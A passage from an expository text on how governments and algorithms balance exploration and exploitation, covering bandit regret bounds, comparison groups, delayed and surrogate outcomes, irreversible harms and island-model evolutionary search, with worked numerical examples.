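| Fixed 10% random share | 23.4 | 56.1 |
| Plain greedy | 42.5 | 112 |

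The winning rule is greedy only in a technical sense, since the imaginary results can lead it to try any arm again. Plain greedy did about ten times worse over 1,200 rounds and about twenty times worse over 3,200. UCB1's poor results also depend on the test problems. When Zhou and colleagues drew success rates that clustered around one third, the fixed random share beat UCB1, with a regret of 15.2 against 22.8 over 1,200 rounds.

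These results support modest exploration that takes the time horizon into account, but they offer no way to preserve the comparison group. Zhou and colleagues prove that their rules eventually settle on a single arm permanently.

### Exploration that nobody orders

A government might avoid the cost of deliberate testing if enough variety arises without it, for example from differences between communities. If the new programme looks best for urban districts and the old one for rural districts, a greedy ministry will keep both in use. Jedor and colleagues cite a large empirical comparison of algorithms that take such differences into account, in which the greedy algorithm came a very close second.

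However, using both programmes is not enough. Goldenshluger and Zeevi show why in *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information*, using a pair of hypothetical worlds. In the version below, with invented numbers, the ministry uses the old programme in rural districts and the new one in urban districts, so it sees only the first two columns of effects.

| | Old, rural (seen) | New, urban (seen) | Old, urban (unseen) | New, rural (unseen) |
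|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| World B | 0 | +10 | +20 | +10 |

The ministry has the same data in world A, where it has made the right choice everywhere, as in world B, where it has made the wrong choice everywhere. Goldenshluger and Zeevi prove that, with only two types of district, the number of wrong assignments under any rule must grow with the logarithm of the horizon, as it would if the ministry knew nothing about the districts.

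The problem can disappear if districts range gradually from urban to rural and effects follow a straight line along that range. The new programme's results would then decline towards the mixed districts in world A and stay level in world B, so the ministry could work out its results in rural districts. This assumes the line continues into districts where nobody has tried the programme. Jedor and colleagues doubt that many practical problems have enough diversity for this to work.

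Having many policies to choose from can also reduce the need for deliberate exploration. If many are nearly as good as the best, a greedy allocator that drops some of them through bad luck will soon find another good one, while UCB is still working through its initial tests. Jedor and colleagues' bound on greedy regret includes the term T · e^(−Nε²/2), where N is the number of policies within ε of the best. For ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is 0.95 with ten such policies, which is too large to give a useful guarantee, and 0.007 with a thousand. A subsidy that can take any value might offer that many near-equivalent options, but a choice between two reading programmes does not.

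Finally, a few enthusiasts can explore on everyone's behalf. Suppose that a fraction q of decision-makers are optimists of the kind described earlier, with a bonus of √(η/n), and that the others may be greedy. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for a given pair of arms, regret is at most of the order of

T · e^(−cη) + η/q,

where c is a positive constant. The first term is the remaining risk of lock-in, and it is the same whether the optimists are few or many. The second is the cost of waiting for them to produce results. If 5% of districts are optimistic instead of all of them, this cost is twenty times higher, but it does not grow with the horizon. Two adventurous districts out of forty might therefore be enough, provided that everyone can read their results and that the programmes would work equally well elsewhere. The second condition is doubtful if adventurous districts also have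 unusually good teachers.

### The price of a reserved comparison group

When communities do not adopt different policies on their own, a government can create a comparison group by keeping some of them on the policy that looks worse. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many communities could later benefit, and for how long. The numbers in the following calculation are all invented for illustration.

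A country has 1,000 communities and keeps 50 of them on the rejected policy for ten years. There is a 10% chance that this policy is better, by 1 unit of benefit per community per year, and a 90% chance that it is worse by the same amount. If it is better, the comparison has an 80% chance of showing this (its power). If it is worse, there is a 1% chance that the comparison wrongly favours it (a false alarm). After ten years, the government moves every community to whichever policy the comparison favours.

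Each reserved community has an expected loss of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units a year. For 50 communities over ten years, the total expected loss is 400 units.

From the eleventh year, the expected gain from correcting a mistake is 0.1 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 80 units a year. False alarms reduce this by 0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9 units, for an expected net gain of 71 units a year.

| Horizon | Gain from corrections | Loss from false alarms | Cost of the reserve | Net |
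|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 160 | 18 | 400 | −258 |
| 20 years | 800 | 90 | 400 | +310 |
| 50 years | 3,200 | 360 | 400 | +2,440 |

The reserve breaks even after 10 + 400/71 ≈ 15.6 years. It is therefore worthwhile for a government choosing a school system for two generations, but not for one that expects to replace both policies within twelve years.

If the chance that the rejected policy is better is 5% instead of 10%, the reserve takes about 25 years to break even. Below about 1.2%, it never breaks even, because false alarms do more harm than corrections do good. A country with only 100 communities would need about 66 years to break even on the same 50-community reserve, since the cost depends on the size of the reserve and the gain on the size of the country. If later benefits are discounted at 3% a year, the reserve still yields a clear net gain over fifty years, but at 10% it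 barely breaks even.

Some of the assumptions favour the reserve, since fifty communities might not give 80% power, especially if their results vary a lot from year to year. Others count against it, because the government could end the comparison early if the answer became clear, and it could detect a false alarm by keeping a few communities on the other policy after the switch. If the rejected policy is worse, each reserved community loses 10 units over the decade.

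### When old records are enough

The calculation treats the difference between the policies as permanent. If it is, the government could close the reserve after ten years and rely on its records. The reason to keep a standing reserve is that the policies' effects may change.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, showed that a rule that tests very little in a stable world must do badly in some changing ones. They take a policy that is normally inferior and make it the best one for a single stretch of time. If the allocator rarely tests this policy, most stretches contain few trials of it, so the change can come and go almost unnoticed. For a horizon of T, their theorem says that

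regret with the change ≥ C · T / (regret without it),

where C depends on the success rates. An allocator that halves its regret in the stable world therefore doubles the minimum in the changing one. UCB1's logarithmic regret without changes implies a loss of at least the order of T/ln T with them, which is almost linear. No rule can keep both losses below the order of √T.

In one of their simulations, three arms ran for 10,000 rounds. The first succeeded 50% of the time, the second 30%, and the third 40%, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when the third arm's success rate rose to 90%. UCB1 detected the improvement quickly because it had tested the third arm so little that the arm's bonus was still large. But when the third arm fell back to 40%, UCB1 took a very long time to return to the first. An arm with 2,000 results averaging 0.9 needs another 8,000 averaging 0.4 before its overall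 average drops to 0.5. In the same way, a policy that worked very well for years can survive long after it has stopped working.

Garivier and Moulines found that two modified rules responded to such changes much sooner. One gives older results less weight, and the other, sliding-window UCB, counts only the most recent ones. Discounting or dropping old results also restarts testing. As a neglected policy's trials drop out of the window, its n falls and its bonus rises, so the allocator has to try it again. With 10,000 assignments and two expected changes, their formula gives a window of about 430 assignments, or eleven years for forty districts. A ministry would have to guess the number of changes in advance. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) reports that, whatever the window's length, sliding-window UCB falls short of the best achievable worst-case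 performance even when there is only one change.

A ministry without a comparison group cannot use old records to save trials when they are right without risking extra trials when they are misleading, because it cannot tell from the records alone which case applies. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (2024) proves that, without some limit on how far current conditions may differ from past ones, no rule that uses old data can outperform ordinary UCB, which ignores them. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about finding the best arm, even for an allocator that knows the old averages exactly.

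Both papers avoid the problem by assuming a known limit on the change. Suppose the old reading programme succeeded 50% of the time ten years ago and the new one succeeds 60% of the time today. If the ministry is sure that the old programme's rate has moved by no more than 5 points, that rate is now between 45% and 55%, and the new programme is better. If the rate could have moved by 15 points, it could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, and the records can't show which programme is better.

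Old records are more useful if they come from a year in which both programmes ran side by side. If the test later becomes easier and raises both success rates equally, the old difference between them still holds. But the difference goes out of date if a change favours one programme, for example because new teachers have trained only in its methods. The ministry needs current results from both programmes to detect such a change.

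## Late outcomes and harms that cannot be undone

Suppose half of a country's 640 communities adopt a new policy. The early results look good, so every three years half of the remaining communities adopt it too. (The rate is invented, and real policies spread at very different speeds.) The policy also does harm that takes fifteen years to appear. By then, only 10 of the 320 communities that did not adopt it at first still do not have it.

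If outcomes vary between communities with standard deviation σ, the average of n communities has a typical chance error, or standard error, of σ/√n. To compare two independent averages, researchers add the squares of their standard errors and take the root. With n₁ adopters and n₀ non-adopters, this gives

standard error = σ · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀).

At the start this is σ√(1/320 + 1/320) ≈ 0.079σ, and in year 15 it is σ√(1/630 + 1/10) ≈ 0.319σ, about four times as large. The last column of the table gives the chance that a standard test at the 5% level would detect a harm of 0.3σ if it appeared that year.

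| Year | Adopters | Non-adopters | Standard error | Chance of detecting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0.079σ | 97% |
| 3 | 480 | 160 | 0.091σ | 91% |
| 6 | 560 | 80 | 0.120σ | 71% |
| 9 | 600 | 40 | 0.163σ | 45% |
| 12 | 620 | 20 | 0.227σ | 26% |
| 15 | 630 | 10 | 0.319σ | 16% |

The smaller group determines nearly all of the error. Leaving out the 310 later adopters would raise the year-15 error only from 0.319σ to 0.321σ. If the country had stopped the policy from spreading when 80 non-adopters remained, it would still have a 71% chance of detecting the harm in year 15. Some vaccine trials lost their placebo groups faster than the country lost its non-adopters, because the organisers offered everyone the vaccine.

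Later adopters can sometimes replace the missing comparison group. If the harm takes fifteen years of exposure to appear, the 160 communities that adopted in year 3 will not show it until year 18, and researchers can compare them with the original adopters until then. This comparison fails if the harm reaches all adopters at once, for example when a recession exposes a weakness in a new pension scheme.

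### Deciding before any results arrive

In the basic bandit problem, the allocator sees each result before making the next choice. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out what happens when results arrive late. They let UCB1 score each policy on the results received so far, and proved that

regret with delay ≤ (bound for UCB1 without delay) + Σ Δᵢ · E[Gᵢ*],

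where Δᵢ is the gap between policy i and the best one, and Gᵢ* is the largest number of policy i's results that are outstanding at any one time. If delays have an upper limit, the extra term does not keep growing with the horizon. Over a long enough horizon, delay is then only a fixed cost added to the ordinary cost of learning.

For policies, this fixed loss can extend over every assignment made. A ministry with forty districts and a fifteen-year delay has up to 600 results outstanding. With the earlier gap of 0.1 between the reading programmes, the delay adds at most 60 missed targets, which is tolerable over 10,000 assignments. But if the ministry makes only 400 assignments over ten years, it makes them all before the first result arrives.

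*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) proved that no generally reliable rule can avoid a loss of this kind, because nothing distinguishes the options before the first results arrive. If each reading programme is equally likely to be the better one, the ministry can expect to miss 600 × 0.05 = 30 targets while it waits, whether it splits the districts evenly or puts them all on one programme. An even split then gives it twenty results a year for each programme, whereas if it chose one programme for everyone, it learns nothing about the other, and a new trial would take another fifteen years.

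Lancewicki and colleagues found a similar difference between two standard algorithms, UCB and successive elimination. UCB can keep choosing one option for the whole delay and then do the same with the next, as in the earlier case of forty districts waiting a year for results. With K options and a fixed delay of d rounds, its extra regret can be of order K · d. Successive elimination rotates through all the options and drops one only when there is high confidence that it is worse. Its extra regret is of order d, however many options there are. In simulations with twenty options, UCB did better without delay, but successive elimination overtook it at a delay of around 200 rounds. Successive elimination also suits a ministry that wants a comparison group, because it keeps each option in use until there is strong evidence against it.

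Delay does more harm when effects change, because a result may describe conditions that no longer exist by the time it arrives. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the best possible regret when outcomes may follow any pattern includes a term of order √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. With 10,000 assignments and a delay of 600 rounds each, √D is about 2,450, and it grows with the number of assignments.

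### When good results arrive first

The fixed-cost result also requires the delay to be unrelated to the outcome. Many policies don't meet this condition, because their benefits appear within a year or two and their harms appear much later. The early record is then biased, and adding more communities makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Lancewicki and colleagues simulated this with three options over 60,000 rounds. Successes of the best option and failures of the other two took 5,000 rounds to arrive, while all other results arrived immediately. UCB favoured the worse options at first and never made up the loss. Ordinary successive elimination permanently dropped the best option, so although it copes well with delays unrelated to the outcome, it can be more dangerous than UCB here.

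Their remedy is to calculate each option's success rate twice, counting the missing results first as all failures and then as all successes. Suppose 100 communities have adopted a policy, 60 have reported, and 48 of those are doing well. The observed success rate is 80%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. The modified algorithm drops an option only when its highest rate is below another option's lowest, after allowing for chance.

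With a gap of 0.1 between two policies, the guarantee depends on how long 97.5% of results take to arrive. Lancewicki and colleagues also constructed cases with this gap in which no algorithm can distinguish the policies using only the first 80% of results. A minister who waits until most of the evidence is in could therefore still have no basis for choosing.

Delayed outcomes remain a problem even when we know how policies are related. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) studies options whose results depend on shared features, so trying one option provides information about others. If delays are unrelated to outcomes, the extra regret from delay is of the same order as in ordinary bandits. If they are related, the worst-case extra regret is larger by a factor of about √n, where n is the number of features, or roughly five times as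 large with 25 features.

### Surrogate outcomes

An allocator can avoid waiting for a late outcome by using a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts it. Doctors use cholesterol as a surrogate for heart disease, and a ministry might use reading scores at age seven to predict qualifications at eighteen. The usual argument for a surrogate is that people or places with good early results also tend to have good late ones. This can be true even when the surrogate ranks policies in the wrong order, as in this invented example.

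| District | Programme | Early score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | A | 50 | 30 |
| Stronger | A | 90 | 70 |
| Weaker | B | 40 | 40 |
| Stronger | B | 80 | 80 |

Across the four districts, early and late scores correlate at 0.88, because the stronger districts do well at both ages. But programme A has the higher early average, 70 against 60, and the lower late average, 50 against 60. A ministry that judged by early scores would therefore choose the programme with the worse late results. Perhaps A drills children for the first test and puts them off reading.

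Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) shows how severe it can be, using an artificial dataset in which the option with the worst final outcome gets the largest boost on the early measure. The early measure and the final outcome had a correlation of +0.77 across individuals but −1 across the options' averages. A rule that maximised the early measure chose the worst option and did 50% worse than choosing at random. In a control version where the boost favoured the best option, the correlation across individuals was almost the same (+0.80), but the rule chose correctly.

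The individual correlation therefore can't show whether a surrogate is safe to use. The allocator needs the correlation across policies, which requires late results from several policies, and a handful gives only a rough estimate. In a real notification system with five message types, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of −0.80 with a very wide margin of error.

### Learning from partial results at Spotify

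An allocator with many complete past cases can do much better than rely on a single early measure. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed to help Spotify recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to. The target was the number of days a user listened to a show during the 60 days after discovering it. Spotify would have to wait 60 days to measure this for a new show, and by then the show would no longer be new.

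Their method uses a Bayesian filter, which updates a prediction as each day's data arrive. It uses earlier shows with complete 60-day records to estimate the average listening pattern, how patterns differ between shows, and how much individual listeners differ from a show's average. Each day of listening to a new show then changes the prediction for every remaining day, by an amount that depends on how closely listening on the two days was correlated in earlier shows. The filter also tracks the prediction's uncertainty, which Thompson sampling can use to keep trying shows that might turn out well.

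Suppose, as a simplified case, that each policy has one early and one late measure, and that the average early and late results of past policies have a correlation of ρ = 0.8. If a new policy's early result is one standard deviation above average, the best prediction is that its late result will be 0.8 standard deviations above average, with a remaining uncertainty of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 standard deviations. The late result still has a 9% chance of being below average. If the correlation had been negative, the same early result would have lowered the prediction.

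Zhang and colleagues define the value of progressive feedback as the information that partial results add about the true average reward, beyond what completed results provide. Their upper bound on regret equals the bound for waiting for completed results, multiplied by e^(−value), plus a small rounding error. In the simplified case, before any late results have arrived, the multiplier is √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between early and late results. Early measures therefore have to predict late results very well to lower the bound much. A correlation of 0.8 lowers it by 40%, but a correlation of 0.5 lowers it by only 13%.

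If early results do not predict the late outcome, the bound stays high until the full delay has passed, no matter how many users the system serves each day. A ministry that enrolls more communities in the meantime gets no earlier warning and exposes more of them to any late harm.

In simulations with real listening data from 200 shows, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The first rated shows by whether users came back the day after discovering them, and it was the only method whose losses did not level off. The second waited for complete records and did about as badly as the first until day 60. Their own method did almost as well as a hypothetical system that received all 60 days of data at once. But when they replaced what it had learned from past shows with an uninformative starting point, it did no better than waiting for complete records.

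Spotify then ran a two-month test that randomly assigned hundreds of millions of users to one of two ways of ranking a shelf of unfamiliar podcasts. Both multiplied the chance that a user would try a show by the number of days the user was expected to listen after trying it. For the control group, the system estimated those days from completed 60-day records and gave new shows a default value. For the treatment group, it estimated them with the filter.

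| Change against the control group, per recommendation seen | New shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| First listens | nearly +30% | slight fall |
| Days of listening over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

Both groups saw about the same number of recommendations, so the gains came from choosing better shows. Six months later, complete records confirmed that the filter had moved recommendations from shows that people soon abandoned to shows they stayed with. First listens fell slightly, so a system judged only on its early measure might have rejected the better method.

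The test supports the filter but not the exploration rule, because the version Spotify tested ranked shows by their predicted value and did not deliberately explore. Spotify could measure the improvement because it kept a comparison group of users on the old ranking and waited for their 60-day results.

A ministry with a new social policy rarely has the past cases that the filter needs, and if the policy is of a new kind, it has none. Spotify had 200 earlier shows in its training data, each with thousands of complete listening records, and could reasonably treat a new show as another of the same kind. A ministry might find twelve earlier reading programmes with fifteen-year results. If early and late effects had a correlation of 0.6 across those twelve, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.87, so the early results might be nearly useless or very informative. Measuring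 the late effects would also have required each programme to keep its own comparison group for the full fifteen years.

### The value of waiting

Some harms continue after a policy ends or cannot be repaired. The analysis so far has assumed that the allocator can stop the loss by switching policies, which makes even a late discovery useful. The earlier calculation for a reserved comparison group likewise counted the full gain from correcting a mistake. But if 630 of 640 communities have already suffered a lasting harm, even a perfect comparison can help only the remaining ten and any future generations. To limit the harm, the country would have needed to expose fewer communities in the first place.

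Economists normally value such restraint using quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The concept comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), whose *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and development is permanent. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) explains the concept with a two-period model that works equally well for a policy that cannot be undone.

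Suppose adopting the policy now brings a community 2 units of benefit in the first period. In the second period, it brings a benefit of 10 units with probability 0.8 and a harm of 20 units with probability 0.2.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 2 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 6 |
| Wait, then decide without new information | 0 | 4 (adopts anyway) | 4 |
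| Wait, then decide knowing the effect | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 (adopts only if good) | 8 |

A government that overlooks the chance to learn values adopting now at 6 and waiting at 4, so it adopts now. If the information will arrive in time, waiting is worth 8, and the government should wait. The quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with the information and without it, 8 − 4 = 4 units. Fisher and Hanemann stress that an irreversible action can still be right. If the first-period benefit were 5 instead of 2, adopting now would be worth 9, more than the 8 from waiting, and the government should adopt now.

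In this model, waiting is better only if the benefit lost during the wait is smaller than the probability of harm times its size. If the harm takes fifteen years to appear and has a 5% probability, it must exceed 15/0.05 = 300 years' worth of the policy's annual benefit to justify waiting. A reliable surrogate that revealed the harm after three years would lower the threshold to 60 years' worth. A government can therefore justify a fifteen-year wait when a policy might cause a catastrophe or is fairly likely to cause serious harm, but hardly for every policy with unknown long-term effects.

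The model also assumes that information arrives even if no one acts. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and think it is typical of environmental decisions, since biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Under dependent learning, people can learn an action's consequences only by taking it, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. They agree that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

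Learning about the late effects of social policies is mostly dependent learning. If all 640 communities wait, nobody finds out what fifteen years under the policy does. Suppose instead that 32 communities adopt now and the rest wait for their results. If those 32 are enough to reveal the effect, the average expected total is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 8 = 7.9 units per community, close to the 8 units expected if the information arrived without any community adopting. But each of the 32 pilot communities has an expected total of 6 units instead of 8, and a 20% chance of serious harm.

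A slow rollout also avoids the problem in the opening example. With 32 adopters and 608 non-adopters, the standard error is 0.181σ and stays there while the others wait. An even split would give 0.079σ, so the ministry gives up precision to limit the number of communities at risk. But waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD notes that a policy's benefits, as well as its costs, may be irreversible, and a child who leaves school unable to read gains little from a better programme ten years later.

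### Exploration in a world with traps

Some experiments are too dangerous to try even in a few communities. The earlier results on exploration assumed that a bad trial loses some reward but leaves the allocator free to choose again. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, removed this assumption for reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards by trial and error. They studied learners that are asymptotically optimal, which means that in any world a computer could simulate, the learner eventually does as well as possible from the situation it has reached. This requirement is weak, because a learner caught in an inescapable trap meets it once it does as well as the trap allows.

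Even so, they proved that such a learner will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated, which here means unable to reach any situation in which it could be destroyed. The main step shows that the learner must keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried some course of action nine times with bad results. In one possible world consistent with everything it has seen, a tenth attempt would bring the highest reward forever. A learner that must do well in every possible world cannot ignore that one, so it tries a tenth time, and by the same reasoning an eleventh. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k, which falls to zero as k grows.

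The same arithmetic applies to forced exploration. If one policy had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in each trial, and the first 100 trials under the perfect-square rule all used it, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Since the trials never end, the chance would approach 100%.

A government can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. The theorem assumes a learner that rules out no computable world, an unlimited future, and a true world in which no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. Governments can rule out a great deal from experience and can stop after a finite number of trials. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for a Bayesian learner to try a doubtful action early on, when the chance of success justifies it, and to give up after a later failure makes success too unlikely. The learner may miss something better, as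 Rothschild's shopkeeper does, but surviving in a dangerous world requires some incomplete learning.

The theorem also concerns a single learner with one life, whereas a country has many communities. If a trial ruins one town's finances, the result is terrible for that town, but the others survive and can learn from it. The whole country faces ruin of the kind the theorem describes only when a harm spreads or binds everyone, as with an escaped pathogen, a banking collapse or a law that removes the means of repealing it. A pilot is not a safe way to learn about a policy that could cause such harm, because limiting the trial to one community does not keep the risk small.

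Cohen and colleagues propose a learner called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When the expected information gain is high enough, it lets a mentor choose and observes what happens. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The method's safety depends on a mentor who can be trusted not to cause a disaster. A ministry could follow the same principle by trying only policies that other countries have used for decades. It would avoid most unknown traps, but would never be the first to discover a better policy.

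For the same reason, a reserved comparison group is often among the safer forms of exploration. Its communities stay on an old policy whose long-term effects are already largely known. The exception is an old policy that itself does irreversible harm. No ministry should leave lead pipes in some towns to measure what replacing them achieves. But if it can replace only a tenth of the pipes each year, it can choose the order by lot and compare the finished towns with those still waiting, without having prolonged anyone's exposure for that purpose.

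## Simulations of separated and connected searchers

So far, every community's results have gone into one shared record, and one rule has chosen from it. A country could instead let its communities search separately and copy one another only occasionally. Different policies would then survive for a while without anyone ordering it. Computer scientists study this arrangement because premature convergence harms the results of their search programs, and philosophers have simulated it for groups of scientists. Both groups have found cases where searchers who share less end up knowing more, though these cases are fairly specific.

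### How selection removes variety

The genetic algorithms described earlier combine pairs of designs. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, reviews proofs about simpler programs that rely mostly on mutation, which makes the loss of variety easier to follow. A basic version starts with a small population of random strings, each made of n zeros and ones. In every round, the program

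1. picks one string at random as the parent,
2. copies it, flipping each digit with probability 1/n,
3. scores the copy, and
4. replaces the lowest-scoring string with the copy, unless the copy scores even lower.

One test problem scores a string by the number of its ones or the number of its zeros, whichever is larger, so all ones and all zeros are both perfect. Suppose there are ten strings of 30 digits. One is all zeros, and another is one digit short of all ones. About 36% of copies come out with no digit flipped, so the perfect string soon has duplicates, which produce more duplicates, each displacing a weaker string. Duplicates fill the population in about 80 rounds. The other string would need about 800 rounds on average to correct its last digit, so the program will probably discard it first. After that, reaching all ones in a single step would require flipping all 30 digits at once,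 which has a chance of about 1 in 10⁴⁴.

The all-ones answer was equally good and disappeared only because the search reached the other answer first. Sudholt reports a proof that small populations almost always lose one of the two answers in this way. Banning exact duplicates does not help, because near-copies with one wrong digit fill the population instead. Forty districts each running a slightly different version of one reading programme would have the same problem, since none would show how a different approach performs.

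Changing which strings compete with each other does help. In deterministic crowding, a copy can replace only its own parent, so the ten strings climb independently. Each is equally likely to reach either answer. The chance that all ten reach the same one is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2%.

### Islands and the traffic between them

The island model separates whole populations instead of single strings. Each island runs its own evolutionary algorithm, and the islands occasionally exchange copies of their best solutions. An incoming solution joins an island's population if it scores well enough against the solutions already there.

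The programmer chooses the number of islands, the migration interval (the number of rounds between exchanges) and the topology (which islands are connected). In a complete topology, every island sends to every other, so a new solution can reach all of them in one exchange. On a ring of forty islands, each island sends only to its two neighbours, so a solution needs twenty exchanges to reach the far side. If forty districts copied one another every five years, a programme could spread to the whole country in five years under the complete topology and in 100 years on the ring.

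Spreading a solution quickly is useful if the solution is good. Sudholt points out that exchange lets solutions from successful islands help those stuck in poor regions, while the periods between exchanges slow the loss of variety. The best settings therefore depend on how often searchers get stuck and how hard it is to get out.

### A fork with a trap

Frahnow and Kötzing (2018), in *Ring Migration Topology Helps Bypassing Local Optima*, designed a problem called FORK to study this. A string of n bits normally scores its number of ones, but two strings score higher than the all-ones string. The optimum, which has zeros in its last r places and ones everywhere else, scores n + 2. The trap, which has its zeros in the first r places instead, scores n + 1.

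Each island holds one string and replaces it with a mutated copy if the copy scores at least as well. The string soon becomes all ones, though very occasionally the island finds the trap or the optimum on the way. From all ones, a mutation must flip exactly the right r digits to reach either string. With n = 100 and r = 2, the chance of reaching each is on the order of 1 in 10,000 per round. From the trap, a mutation must flip 2r particular digits at once to reach the optimum, and the chance of that is on the order of 1 in 100 million.

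An island reaches the trap before the optimum with probability exactly 1/2, because the two are symmetric. Reversing the order of the digits swaps the trap and the optimum and leaves every other score unchanged, so every route to the trap has an equally likely mirror image that leads to the optimum.

Frahnow and Kötzing measured the total number of strings the islands evaluate before every island holds the optimum. The last column of the table gives orders of magnitude, ignoring constants and logarithms.

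| Arrangement | Growth in evaluations | n = 100, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One searcher | n^(2r) | 100 million |
| Isolated islands | at least n^(2r) · log λ for each of λ islands | 100 million per island |
| Complete topology, best settings | n^(1.5r) | 1 million |
| Ring, best settings | at most n^r · (log n)² | 10,000 |

A single searcher often finishes quickly, but its average is dominated by the half of all runs that fall into the trap.

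Under the complete topology, the main risk is that one island finds the trap and sends it to all the others before any island has found the optimum. Suppose 50 islands exchange solutions every 20,000 rounds on average. Some island will probably find the optimum within a few hundred rounds, so the chance that an exchange spreads the trap first is on the order of 1%. If that happens, all 50 islands are stuck, and escaping takes on the order of 100 million evaluations, so this risk adds about 1 million evaluations to the average. Waiting for the exchange that spreads the optimum adds another 50 × 20,000 = 1 million. A shorter interval would make the trap more likely to spread first, and a longer one would lengthen the wait, which is why no setting does better than the order of n^(1.5r).

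On a ring, an exchange passes the trap only to the two neighbouring islands. The others stay at all ones and keep searching. Once one of them finds the optimum, that solution spreads round the ring and replaces the trap wherever the two meet. The islands can therefore exchange solutions with little risk that one bad solution will reach them all.

The ring's advantage is proved for large n and may not appear at n = 100. The factor (log n)² alone is about 20 at that size, and the proof's conditions allow several million evaluations. The theorem establishes how the number of evaluations grows with problem size, so it doesn't guarantee that a ring of forty searchers will beat a fully connected group.

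### Why isolation is not enough

If ten islands never exchange anything, the chance that all of them fall into the trap first is 1 in 1,024, so at least one will almost certainly find the optimum fairly quickly. But about five of the ten will be stuck, and they cannot learn from the others. That may not matter to an engineer who needs only one good design, but a country would be leaving about half its communities on the worse policy while neighboring communities used the better one.

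Isolation works poorly even for the engineer when a problem has several forks in a row. Suppose forty islands each face ten forks, and at each fork an island has a 1/2 chance of taking a wrong turn that it cannot reverse by itself.

| Arrangement | Chance that some island gets all ten right |
|---|---|
| All copy whoever chooses first | 1/1,024, or 0.1% |
| No exchange at all | 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)⁴⁰, or 3.8% |
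| Separate choice at each fork, then exchange | all but certain |

In the last case, the search fails only if all forty islands take the wrong turn at the same fork. The chance of this happening at any of the ten forks is about 1 in 100 billion. This calculation assumes that islands choose independently at every fork, even though they have just copied one another.

Lässig and Sudholt (2018), in *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms*, recall an earlier proof of theirs that does not need this assumption. They constructed a problem on which islands that alternate between isolation and exchange find the optimum in polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of the problem's size. With very high probability, one large population needs exponential time, and so do islands that never exchange anything.

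Sudholt's survey explains how this works. The string consists of blocks that a program has to solve from left to right. In each block, it can collect either ones or zeros, and at first both score the same. Later the zeros stop counting, but a program that collected them would have to change too many digits at once to switch to ones. About half the islands therefore get stuck at each block, and successful islands replace them at the next exchange.

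An exchange copies the whole string, including blocks that the islands have not yet started on. If the islands began the next block immediately after an exchange, they might all make the same choice. Those later digits do not yet affect the score, so mutation scrambles them differently on each island if the islands stay isolated for long enough. Districts that copy a programme might similarly need time apart before they make independent decisions again, especially if they also hire the same trainers and consultants.

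The interval between exchanges also has to be long enough for good choices to score higher than bad ones. If islands exchange solutions while ones and zeros still score the same, solutions from an island on the wrong path can take over an island on the right one. Copying a policy because of its early results carries a similar risk when its harms appear late.

The same feature appears in the more familiar problem of finding an Eulerian cycle, a route that crosses every connection in a network exactly once and returns to its start. Lässig and Sudholt studied a network of two loops that meet at one point, where a simple search program makes a poor choice with probability 1/3. With m connections, the program finds a solution in about m³ steps after a good choice and about m⁴ after a poor one. With five islands that rarely exchange solutions, the chance that all of them choose poorly is only 1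 in 243. If exchanges are very frequent, the first island to choose can spread its choice to all the others, and extra islands then help very little.

When a problem contains no traps, more connection is better. Lässig and Sudholt (2018) report that if one population would need up to 10,000 rounds on average to find an improvement, islands on a one-way ring that exchange solutions every round need on the order of √10,000 = 100. On a grid whose opposite edges join up, they need on the order of the cube root, about 22. Without traps, every island that receives the best solution starts looking for the next improvement, so faster spreading means more islands searching from that solution.

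### Greedy learners in separate groups

In the island models, each solution has an exact score, but policy results depend partly on chance, so a group can abandon the better option after a few bad years. Hedden and Raghavan tested whether separation still helps when chance affects results. In their simulation, decision-makers arrive one at a time and choose greedily between two arms. In one version, all of them see the full record. In the other, they are divided into k groups and see only their own group's results, plus a few initial results that everyone shares.

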